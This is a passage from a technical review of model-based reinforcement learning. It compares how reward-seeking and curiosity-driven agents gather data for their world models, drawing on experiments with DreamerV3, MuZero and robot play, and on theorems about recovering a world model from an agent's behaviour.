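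Gwern Branwen takes this to its extreme and argues that an optimal agent's model may be arbitrarily smaller than the world. Gwern's example is a version of the board game Othello with a button marked "win", which the agent can press on the first move. The optimal agent presses it and never learns anything about Othello. Gwern applies this argument only to agents that have converged on the best policy. In a complicated world, or if training stops early, pursuing reward may well produce a rich model.

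The example depends on the button giving the highest possible reward. If winning on the board were worth more, an agent that knew nothing about Othello might still press the button forever, and its observations would always match its predictions. A model can safely leave out the rest of the game only if no better policy exists there. As with the decoys, data from the agent's current policy may not be enough to rule one out.

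### Accurate predictions and bad control

Experiments by Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, support the view that accuracy everywhere is the wrong target. They collected 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, from an agent that plans with its learned model. They compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward the agent earned by using it. The agent tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on an expert's trajectories, but there was no clear trend between reward and accuracy on data from the whole state space.

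The agent had collected the training data while pursuing its task, so none of the models in this comparison had good data on the rest of the state space. The experiment therefore could not show how much a broadly accurate model would help. In a separate test, a cart-pole model trained on the agent's own data rapidly got worse at predicting a grid of points across the state space.

Lambert and colleagues also showed that a model with a low average loss can still make errors that greatly reduce reward. They took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, where experts earned more than 179, and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's accuracy on its validation data slightly improved. The two models' plans were similar except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions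 led to a different push. Because the changes were deliberately chosen to lower the reward, the result does not show how often such errors arise by accident.

One proposal is to give each training transition less weight the further it lies from the optimal trajectory. In cart-pole this improved performance when data were scarce. But the agent did worse when all its training points lay very close to the optimal trajectory, because randomness in its planner led to small departures that the model couldn't predict accurately. Even an agent with one task therefore needs a model that is accurate near its path as well as on it. The weighting also requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance, and an agent that is still learning doesn't know it.

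### Judging a policy the agent has not followed

To improve, an agent has to evaluate policies other than its current one. In theory, MuZero's training could produce a model that evaluates them well. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) explains that *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connected a simplified version of MuZero's loss to value equivalence, since a low loss means the model's value errors must also be low. The 2024 paper then tests whether the trained model is value equivalent.

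They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states the agents visited, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. Predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon increased to ten steps, or five in Breakout, although MuZero had trained the model on sequences of that length.

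He and colleagues next examined every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three tasks and at different stages of training, the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error about its reward. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies the same agents followed later. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so an early model could not reliably evaluate the better policies the agent had yet to find. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because rewards hardly differ between policies over only five steps.

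These errors limited planning. MuZero's tree search normally favours actions to which its policy network gives high probability. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. Searching with the learned model then did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics in cart-pole, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning gave a limited improvement over the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout.

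The test was harsher than ordinary use because He and colleagues had replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, which probably took the model through unfamiliar sequences. In normal operation, planning substantially improved the agents' performance throughout training. Still, the results suggest that the policy network not only speeds up the search but also keeps it among action sequences that the model predicts well. The same guidance presumably makes the agent less likely to try the unusual actions whose results would correct the model.

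### When the reward changes

The robot's mistake about the right door was harmless because the cellar and the attic were worth the same. Suppose someone leaves a tool in the cellar, raising the cellar's value to 2, and tells the robot. The right door is now worth 1.8, but the robot's model still predicts that it leads to the attic, so the robot values it at 0.36. The robot goes left and loses 0.9. The left door leads to the kitchen, as the model predicts, so the robot sees no sign of a mistake. The model has become a decoy although the house's dynamics have not changed. A forced departure from the usual route can also expose ignored errors, as the detours in Manhattan did.

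A new task does not always require a full model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to predict the results of actions in a tabletop block-arranging task. A partial version considered only the actions that suited a set of intended outcomes. When the experimenters added more blocks but kept the same intended outcomes, planning with the partial model took fewer simulated steps and earned more reward than planning with the full one. However, the tasks were closely related, and the partial model gained by leaving out useless actions, which is different from being wrong about an action that a new task makes useful.

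### Reading a model off an agent's choices

If one change of task can expose one error, an agent that does well at enough different tasks should have few errors in its world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging dynamics, and that the agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other.

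A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a particular action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of $n$ such goals has depth $n$. A composite goal offers alternatives, such as repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer, and its depth is that of its longest alternative. The agent satisfies the regret bound with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

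$$\Pr(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi \Pr(\psi \mid \pi).$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to estimate this probability from the agent's behaviour. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, and the agent must commit to one at the start. Both require it to pull the lever ten times, returning to the lever after each pull. The first succeeds if the hatch opens at most $r$ times, and the second if it opens more than $r$ times.

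The hatch opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than" when $r$ is 2 and on "at most" when $r$ is 3. This switch shows that the median number of openings is 3, which suggests that the hatch opens on each pull with a probability of about 0.3. More pulls give a finer estimate. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

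For every transition, the resulting estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.20 and 0.02 at the same depths, so even a rather unsuccessful agent must have an accurate model if the goals are long enough.

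The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, it allows an error of about 0.005 at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1. This is nearly five times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals that must come true at the next step. To open the hatch immediately, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such goals places no limit on the error of a model recovered from the agent's choices.

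One might object that the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. The goals in the proof are bets on how often a particular transition happens, so it is unsurprising that an agent must predict well to bet well. The proof requires only about $n$ of these goals for each transition, which is a weaker assumption than competence at everything, but some goal has to test every transition that the theorem recovers. An agent might complete many long tasks in one part of its environment without knowing anything about another part. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

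### Randomised agents, hidden states and simpler goals

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin for every bet, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Below that rate, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound is looser.

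Cifuentes also proves the result for environments where the agent sees only partial or ambiguous observations. It holds even if all the states look identical, because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time to achieve them. The agent can bet on how often the hatch will open and then wander at random until it has pulled the lever often enough, without ever noticing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know the dynamics at all.

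Another of Cifuentes's theorems uses much simpler goals. The bet that the hatch opens at most three times in ten covers many sequences of openings and failures, each of which counts as a separate alternative. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, such as "the hatch opens on the next pull" and "the hatch stays shut for the next $k$ pulls". If the hatch opens with probability 0.3 on each pull, it stays shut for three pulls with probability 0.34 and for four with probability 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers "stays shut" when $k$ is 3 and "opens" when $k$ is 4. Those two choices place the probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

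Real agents usually do well at some goals and fail at others, so Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent's average regret $\bar\delta$ is low over the goals used in the proof. The agent may also randomise. One version of the resulting bound on the average error is roughly $1.7/\sqrt n + 1.5\,\bar\delta$.

A small average error can be misleading in a large environment, where most transitions are impossible. With 100 states, the probabilities of moving to each one add up to 1, so they average 0.01. A useless model that gave every transition a probability of zero would therefore have an average error of only 0.01. This version of the bound rules out even that model only if the average regret is below 0.7%.

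Nayebi's results for partial observability concern memory as well as prediction. Suppose two corridors look the same, but walking forward reveals a door 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way in both, and will do badly in at least one. Low regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the corridors. The bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent will bet on the door whether the chance of seeing it is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds.

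As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to represent distinctions that its goals never test.

### What a single reward can reveal

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that seems to conflict with this. The paper studies agents that learn action values, which are the expected returns from taking each action in each state and then following the agent's policy. For almost any single reward function, the exact action values determine all the dynamics of a deterministic environment with finitely many states.

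This works because a typical reward function gives no two states the same value. If the attic is worth 0.41 and the cellar 0.40, the right door has a value of 0.369 or 0.360 depending on where it leads, so its value identifies the room. The exceptions are environments where some states share a value, such as a maze with a reward only at the goal, where all places equally far from the goal have the same value.

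When actions have random outcomes, one number per action no longer determines the outcome probabilities. In general, the agent then needs as many goals as there are states. If each action can lead to at most $N$ states, $2N - 1$ suitable goals are enough, or three when each action has two possible outcomes.

The result doesn't conflict with Nayebi's point, because it assumes exact values for every action in every state, including actions the agent never tries. A robot can choose the better of two doors every time without knowing the exact value of the other. If it has never opened that other door, its estimate of the door's value is no more trustworthy than a world model's prediction of what lies behind it.

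Letcher and colleagues' experiments are more favourable to reward-seeking than this suggests. They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then fitted a world model to the agents' action values. Policies trained entirely inside that model were almost optimal for three unfamiliar goals, including reaching a target velocity, although none of the original goals involved velocity. Better-performing agents also tended to yield more accurate models.

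Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method rather than the agent. The action values had a normalised error of 0.57, while the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The method assumed deterministic dynamics and used the known reward functions, which both help narrow down the model. In another task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, agents trained on position goals and on velocity goals yielded almost identical models, about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Such similar errors suggest a common source, perhaps the extraction method or similar training data. Both tasks are also small and deterministic, so pursuing a few goals probably takes the agent through much of the state space.

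### From competence back to data

Together, these theorems imply that an agent must have an accurate model of all but the rarest events if it does well at long goals that test every transition. An agent can do well at one task, or at many tasks that all leave the same part of the environment untested, without such a model.

The theorems also do not specify how the agent obtained its data. Richens and colleagues illustrated their result with agents trained on trajectories from a random policy, in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer trajectories could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. These agents had acquired their models without collecting data in pursuit of reward or out of curiosity. An agent could also acquire a model by pursuing a long series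 of different rewards, as in reward-free exploration, or by learning to predict human-written text, as language-model agents do.

An agent that has only its own experience cannot reliably do well at long goals that depend on the result of an action it has never tried, unless something else it has observed reveals what the action does. This problem may not show in its performance on its own task.

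## Experiments with reward-driven and curiosity-driven agents

In a fair comparison, the reward-driven and curiosity-driven agents use the same learning algorithm and differ only in what they act to maximise. Most recent comparisons of this kind use DreamerV3, a 2023 version of Dreamer.

DreamerV3's world model summarises the agent's observations so far in a latent state, with one part that serves as memory and another that varies at random. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Other networks use the latent state to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. All these networks train on sequences drawn at random from the replay buffer.

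The policy then trains on imagined trajectories, without interacting with the environment. Each trajectory starts from a latent state of recorded experience, and the world model predicts what would follow from the agent's actions, usually for 15 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that point. Training makes actions with higher imagined returns more likely. To make the agent curious, an experimenter replaces the reward in these trajectories with a curiosity reward. Even a reward-driven DreamerV3 agent explores a little more than the greedy agent of the earlier sections, because it gets a small bonus for keeping its actions random.

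### When one agent learns from another's data

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the data that one reward-driven agent collects are enough for another agent to learn the same task. The experiments used 31 tasks: 18 in simulated movement and control, eight with a robot arm and five in simple video games. Three kinds of DreamerV3 agent trained on each task, each in a different way.

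- The active agent collected its own data for a million steps.
- The passive agent had the active agent's complete replay buffer from the start, but added nothing to it.
- The tandem agent trained on exactly the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random initial weights.

The passive and tandem agents generally earned less reward than the active agent, even though all three learned from the same experience. Passive agents sometimes improved faster at first, because they had successful episodes to learn from straight away, but many later became unstable or got worse.

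In one task, the agent had to move a ball through a maze from the top left corner to the bottom right, and only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues drew each trained agent's route on a map showing how many visits to each cell the buffer contained. The median cell along the active agent's route had 650 visits, compared with 54.5 along the passive agent's route and 37 along the tandem agent's. In unfamiliar parts of the maze, the passive agent's model could be badly wrong. At one point it reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was still far away.

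They explain the difference by self-correction. A policy trained inside a model learns to exploit the model's errors, especially overestimates of reward. The active agent corrects these overestimates by acting on them, as greedy agents do. The passive and tandem agents never observe the results of their own plans, so they keep pursuing rewards that exist only in the model. This leads them to states with little data, where the model is even less accurate. Consistent with this explanation, the passive and tandem agents' critics predicted high returns from starting states where the agents earned little.

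A further experiment tested how much of the problem was due to the world model. At every training step, a tandem agent received a copy of the active agent's model, so only the policy was its own. Copying the model removed nearly all of the deficit in a task with a hopping robot, but a large deficit remained in a task with a four-legged robot. Both the model and the policy therefore contributed to the failures.

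Passive agents that trained in the active agent's fixed final model did no better than ordinary passive agents. That model was good enough for the active agent's own policy, but often not for training a new policy on the same task. This fits the earlier finding that MuZero's models predict the results of the agent's own behaviour much better than those of other behaviour.

The experiment partly favours reward-seeking, since the active agent usually found the data its own policy needed. Its data were insufficient mainly for other agents, including near copies of itself. In a small test with one run per setting, even a slight difference in initial weights made a tandem agent do worse.

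### Expert data and exploration data

Chen and colleagues also split the active agent's buffer in half and treated the later half as expert data, because it came mostly from a skilled agent. Including the agent's early, less skilled attempts made the data more useful. Passive agents trained on the later half alone generally did worse than those trained on the same number of steps drawn from the whole buffer, and their models made larger errors on the routes they took.

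The maze was an exception, but it supports the same explanation. The active agent had solved it by the middle of training, so the later half of the buffer was mostly repetition. A sample from the whole buffer worked less well than the early half alone, probably because half of that sample came from the repetitive later data.

They then had the active agent collect data with Plan2Explore's curiosity reward, which is the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors. The agent also trained a separate policy for the task in the same model, but used that policy only for evaluation. Maps of the maze showed that the reward-driven agent kept to certain routes towards the goal, while the curious agent visited the whole maze much more evenly.

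Passive agents trained on curiosity data generally got more reward than the curious agents that had collected the data. In some tasks the passive agents matched the reward-driven active agent, so the broad data largely made up for the lack of self-correction.

However, agents trained on data from a purely curious agent did much worse than agents trained on the reward-driven agent's data in two hard tasks: making a four-legged robot run using camera images, and picking up and placing an object with a robot arm. Many episodes in the curious agent's buffer had little to do with the task. A curious agent also has no reason to keep practising a fast gait once its ensemble's predictions of the result agree, although running well depends on fine details of that gait.

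In a few tasks, agents trained on curiosity data had low model error but earned little reward, so a model can be accurate across a wide range of states without the agent having learned what to do in them. One of these tasks gave a reward only when the tip of a simulated arm reached a small target, so the data contained few examples of success.

A mixed reward avoids some of these problems:

$$r_t = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\, r_{\text{disag}}, \qquad w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}} = 1$$

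In the maze, an agent that weighted task reward and curiosity equally still explored widely, but concentrated more on the area near the goal. For the running robot, equal weights led to more reward than the task reward alone, especially for passive agents. The best curiosity weight tested was 0.9 for both the maze and the pick-and-place task. In pick-and-place, a curiosity weight of 1 did much worse than pure task reward, so a small amount of task reward seems to have been enough to direct the exploration to useful places. The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the two rewards, so 0.9 does not mean that the agent spent 90% of its time exploring. As with other exploration bonuses, the designer has to find a good weight by trial and error.

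Another way to get mixed data is to alternate between behaviours. When Hansen and Wang collected data for their video model, they often switched between random, expert and curiosity-driven behaviour within a single episode.

### A little data of one's own

Under the self-correction account, a passive agent should improve if it can test its own plans. Chen and colleagues let passive agents add 2,000 steps of their own experience to the buffer at regular intervals. When these steps made up 10% of the data, the agents generally performed as well as the active agent. With 1%, some agents did worse than with no data of their own, perhaps because they improved after each addition and then overfitted to the old data before the next one.

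An adaptive schedule needed less additional data. Every 5,000 steps, the agent compared its model's error on its own test episodes with the error on episodes from the buffer. If the first error was more than 1.35 times the second, the agent added 2,000 steps of its own experience to the buffer. This brought performance to about the same level with an average of 5.67% additional data, ranging from none in two tasks to 20% in another. These percentages exclude the test episodes. Each check required four test episodes, and an episode in the maze lasts 500 steps, so one check there used as many steps as one addition to the buffer.

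The agent collected these data by following its task policy, so they were reward-driven. They worked because the agent went where its model predicted reward and found out whether the prediction was correct. An agent that pursues reward therefore collects data about the particular mistakes that its current policy depends on, which broad exploration may not provide. Pursuing reward is much less reliable for correcting the opposite kind of mistake, where the model undervalues a place.

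### Curiosity first, task later

The agents in these experiments had one task, but curiosity should be more useful when an agent doesn't yet know its task. Later experiments of that kind followed the design of Plan2Explore (2020), in which the agent explores first and trains a policy for the task afterwards.

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, applied this pattern to a version of MuZero with an additional loss for predicting features of future observations. Their curiosity reward was the error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, which is high for unfamiliar observations. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements such as gathering resources and making tools, the agent explored for 150 million steps and then practised with the game's reward for one million.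 It reached a score of 16.4, compared with 4.4 for the same kind of agent that only had the million steps of practice. (The score is an average of success rates that favours rare achievements.)

DreamerV3 scored 14.5 after a million steps with no curiosity phase, so a better reward-driven learner could close most of the gap without the 150 million steps of exploration. Only part of the curious agent's advantage came from its world model. When Walker and colleagues reset the dynamics part of the model before the practice phase, the agent did worse, and when they also reset the policy it had learned while exploring, it did worse still.

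The benefit depended on how similar the two phases were. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles the same objects in both phases, curiosity made the agent learn faster but did not improve its final performance. In Meta-World, another set of robot-arm tasks, the practice phase introduced new objects, and the curious agent had a small advantage only for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Its knowledge of how the arm moves was still correct, but it had no experience of the new objects.

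### Twenty-four ways to explore

In the largest comparison so far, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 exploration objectives in DreamerV3 agents. Nine are forms of curiosity, which reward prediction error, model uncertainty or learning progress. Four reward visits to states unlike those already seen. The other eleven reward the ability to bring about distinguishable outcomes reliably, which the researchers call competency.

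The design isolates the effect of the data well because the exploration reward trains only the exploration policy, not the world model. Each objective therefore affects the model only through the experience the agent collects. While exploring, the agents also record task rewards without pursuing them, so they can later train a policy for the task in imagination.

One experiment addresses the question of this report directly. A simulated two-legged robot has three tasks, called Stand, Walk and Run. A reward-driven agent collected a million steps of data while pursuing the reward for Stand, and other agents collected a million steps in the same environment while pursuing exploration rewards. Each agent then trained policies for all three tasks inside its own model. Let $J_m$ be the return that an exploring agent's model supports on a task, $J_{\text{Stand}}$ the return that the Stand agent's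 model supports, and $J_{\text{task}}$ the return of an agent trained on that task's own reward. The transfer gain is

$$100 \times \frac{J_m - J_{\text{Stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}}.$$

For Run, $J_{\text{task}}$ is about 553. If the model trained on exploration data supported a return of 400 and the Stand agent's model supported 200, the gain would be (400 − 200)/553, or 36%. A positive gain means that exploration data were better for the new task than data collected while learning to stand, but they could still be worse than data collected while learning to run.

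Curiosity objectives produced the largest average gains on Walk and Run. The result also depended on the form of the world model and on whether the agent received camera images or joint readings. With images, competency objectives did much worse than curiosity or the search for unfamiliar states.

Training the reward-driven agent to stand favours curiosity in this comparison, because an agent that has learned to stand earns the most reward by staying upright and has little reason to try fast movements. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on one reward can leave the model short of data for another task. An agent trained to run would probably have done better on the other two tasks, since it has to stay upright and move at slower speeds before it can run.

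Keller and colleagues also tested exploration on 25 control tasks with joint readings. Before any practice on a task, many of the exploring agents did as well as agents trained on its reward. The results were much weaker in Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, where the best agent reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's score after five million steps of exploration. Success in Craftax depends on long chains of achievements, and an agent that does not pursue them may seldom complete the later steps.

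The exploring agents improved greatly once they were trained on the game's reward. Keller and colleagues kept each agent's world model and replay buffer, reset its task policy and trained it on the reward for 500,000 steps. The best agent had explored with an objective called Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty, one relative to recent states and the other relative to the agent's whole history. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that learned from scratch for the same number of steps.

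A purely reward-driven agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach a score of 15.8, more than six times the roughly 0.5 million that the curious agent needed after exploring. But the curious agent had already explored for five million steps, which brought its total to 5.5 million, so for this one task curiosity used more data than it saved. If the same exploration served two tasks with equal savings, the totals would be 6.0 million steps for the curious agent and 6.2 million for the reward-driven agent, and the curious agent's advantage would grow with each further task.

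Exploration objectives differ a great deal. The next table gives their average improvement over learning from scratch after task practice, as a percentage of a reward-trained agent's return. It covers nine combinations of environment and world model.

| What the exploring agent seeks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| States far from known ones (Proto-RL) | +25.8% |
| States new both recently and overall (Never Give Up) | +23.8% |
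| Unfamiliar observations, as in Walker and colleagues | +20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | +19.8% |
| Prediction error | +17.7% |
| States far from known ones (a version of APT) | −1.7% |

The objectives in the top and bottom rows share nearly the same idea but use different methods to learn the features in which they measure distance, so the details of an objective can matter as much as its general type. Plain prediction error did well here and was among the best objectives in Craftax before practice, but it produced the worst model in the noisy pixel grid of *Curiosity-Critic*. Craftax and the environments here presumably contain little as unpredictable as a noisy screen.

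### What curiosity misses

An exploring agent can also fail to find what a task requires. Keller and colleagues let agents explore a simulated kitchen with a robot arm for a million steps, then tested them on six tasks. With one of the curiosity objectives, agents succeeded at the microwave task in every test. However, none of the 24 objectives led to any success at opening the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to any success at turning on the bottom burner, in 20% of tests.

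These failures may occur partly because the arm has to make several precise movements before it discovers anything new about a cabinet door. Until then, the predictors in an ensemble might all predict that the door stays shut, so the agent would have little incentive to keep pulling at it. A reward for moving the hand closer to the handle would guide the arm there more directly.

More training in imagination can make missing data more harmful. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues varied how long the task policy trained inside the frozen model before practice began. Increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but reduced the agent's gain from later practice. With 500,000 updates, the initial score rose no further and the gain from practice became much smaller. They suggest that the policy became committed to the parts of the game that the model already represented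 well. For the two-legged robot, though, more training in imagination helped at both stages.

### Gaps in the data

The experiments so far compare complete agents that choose their own data. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the data directly. They generated 23 datasets in simple navigation environments and used them to train six methods, one of which learns a world model and plans with it.

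In one environment, two rooms share a wall with a single door, and the agent has to reach a point in the other room. With three million steps of good data, in which about 35% of trajectories passed through the door, the planner succeeded in 79.6% of tests. With the same amount of data but no trajectories through the door, it succeeded in 34.4%. A reward-seeking agent whose reward was always in its own room would leave the same kind of gap in its data.

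The planner still succeeded in about a third of tests, so its model had learned something about passing through an opening it had never used. A different method succeeded in every test with either dataset. It represents places so that the distance between them reflects the number of steps from one to the other. How much harm the missing data does can therefore depend on the learning method.

The planner was less sensitive to the quality of the behaviour in its training data. It still worked fairly well with data from random actions, in which the agent usually stayed close to its starting point, while most of the other methods did badly. After training on random movement in as few as five mazes, it could also find its way in new ones, which none of the other five methods did reliably. These random data covered a wide area because every trajectory began at a random location. As with the random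 walks in Manhattan, a single starting point would have given much poorer coverage.

### Robots that play

The drawbacks of exploration are more obvious on real robots, where collecting data takes hours and a bad action can break something. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) compared three kinds of data for training a video model of a robot arm: human demonstrations of tasks, people playing freely with objects through the robot, and the robot playing on its own. For robot play, one AI model proposed instructions based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and another controlled the arm to attempt them. The system could run for up to eight hours without supervision.

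The models were tested on more than 500 clips from over 20 robot policies. The table gives the average perceptual difference between the predicted and real videos, where lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
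| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, robot play reduced the difference by 2% for successful actions but by 18% for missed grasps. Demonstrations contain many successes but few failures, and the model trained on them often predicted success when the robot had failed.

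The model trained on robot play was also more useful than the one trained on demonstrations. Across 18 robot policies, success rates inside the play-trained model had a correlation of 0.88 with success rates on the real robot. Training a policy inside this model improved its real success rate by up to 65%. When Yin and colleagues did the same inside the demonstration-trained model, the policy learned to exploit cases where the model wrongly predicted success, and its real success rate could fall.

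The advantage of robot play depends on more than variety. The model trained on human play was the worst of the three at predicting how well policies would perform, and it often produced blurry videos. Yin and colleagues suggest that people's play did not resemble the policies' behaviour. The data from robot play were both varied and similar to what a robot policy would do.

The playing robot had no curiosity reward. It tried to follow one instruction after another, and its frequent failures made the data more varied. The algorithm for reward-free exploration similarly gets broad data by pursuing many different goals.

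*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) trains a world model on play data from a real robot, then uses reward maximisation to find and correct errors. It searches inside the model for policies with unrealistically high returns, which show where the model or the predicted reward is wrong, and collects new data there. It repeats this seven times with a humanoid robot that has to pick up a box.

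One can also look directly for the data that expert demonstrations lack. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, whose maze experiment with expert trajectories appeared in the first section, measures how much the next state depends on the action in a given dataset. Suppose an expert in some state can take two actions with different, certain results. If the expert takes each action half of the time, every step provides one bit of information about which result belongs to which action. If the expert takes one action 99% of the time, a step provides only 0.08 bits on average. The paper proves that this quantity limits how much a model's predictions can gain from knowing the action, if the test has the same mix of states and actions as the data. A model that has learned the right general rule can still do well on a different mix.

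The method rewards an agent for transitions in which the action is easy to identify from the result, and for reaching states that the data do not yet cover well. In a simulated manipulation task with camera images, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 episodes collected this way predicted the robot hand's response to actions as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The other exploration methods in the comparison, including some with curiosity rewards, did not consistently improve this accuracy. Their objectives lead the agent to unfamiliar or uncertain situations, which are not necessarily those where the effect of the action is unclear.

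### How a replay buffer keeps early exploration

A replay buffer keeps some of the variety of an agent's early behaviour, but for how long depends on which data it discards.

Suppose a robot visits the cellar for 1,000 steps early in training and never returns. After a million steps, a buffer that keeps everything still contains all 1,000, which are 0.1% of its data. Many buffers instead discard the oldest data when they are full. The original DreamerV3 buffer does this and holds about a million observations, so within another million steps it will contain no data from the cellar.

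*Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to find the shortest route around a barrier in a small grid world. As the agent improved, its visits concentrated on the best route, and a neural-network world model trained on recent data began to make errors in places the agent had explored earlier. Among the neural-network models tested, only one that kept training on all past experience was useful for planning in this environment. Agents that planned with the others earned almost no reward.

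This kind of forgetting comes from the way neural networks learn. A linear model can avoid it without storing any past transitions. Let $\phi_t$ be a list of features of the state and action at step $t$, and $y_t$ the resulting change in state. The weights that best fit all the data so far are

$$W = A^{-1}B, \qquad A = \sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^\top, \qquad B = \sum_t \phi_t y_t^\top.$$

Each new transition adds a term to the two sums and removes nothing, so the data from the cellar keep their influence however long ago the robot was there. In Liu and colleagues' tests, their linear model with a large set of suitable features equalled or beat a neural network with full replay. They did not try it on camera images, where linear models are likely to struggle.

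For neural networks with a limited buffer, *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. A buffer with room for 262,000 steps would contain about 262 of the 1,000 cellar steps after a million steps in total, and about 26 after ten million. *ARROW* (2026) uses two buffers of this size, one for recent data and one for a random sample of the whole history. Together they hold half as much as DreamerV3's original buffer, and performance on the paper's benchmarks was not noticeably worse.

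Reservoir sampling preserves the proportions of the original experience. If an agent has spent nearly all its time on one route, the sample will consist almost entirely of that route. The sample also can't contain anything the agent never experienced.

An agent's policy can also lose a skill while its world model stays intact. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all past experience in the replay buffer. By the end, the agent's average return on the second task was between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs, below the passing score of 0.6. But the model still distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones on that task as well as it had when the task was new.

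To test this, Nijjer froze the model and retrained the policy entirely on imagined experience from the old task. Ordinary reinforcement learning in imagination did not reliably restore the skill in any run. When the policy instead learned to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined trajectories, it recovered the skill in all three runs with no new steps in the environment. Without replay, the network overwrote what it had represented about the old task, leaving nothing intact to retrain the policy from.

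The study is small, but it affects how to interpret the other experiments, most of which evaluate a world model at least partly by the reward an agent earns with it. A low reward may mean that the data never covered what the task requires, that the model has forgotten it, or that the policy fails to use a model that is still accurate.

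## Language-model agents

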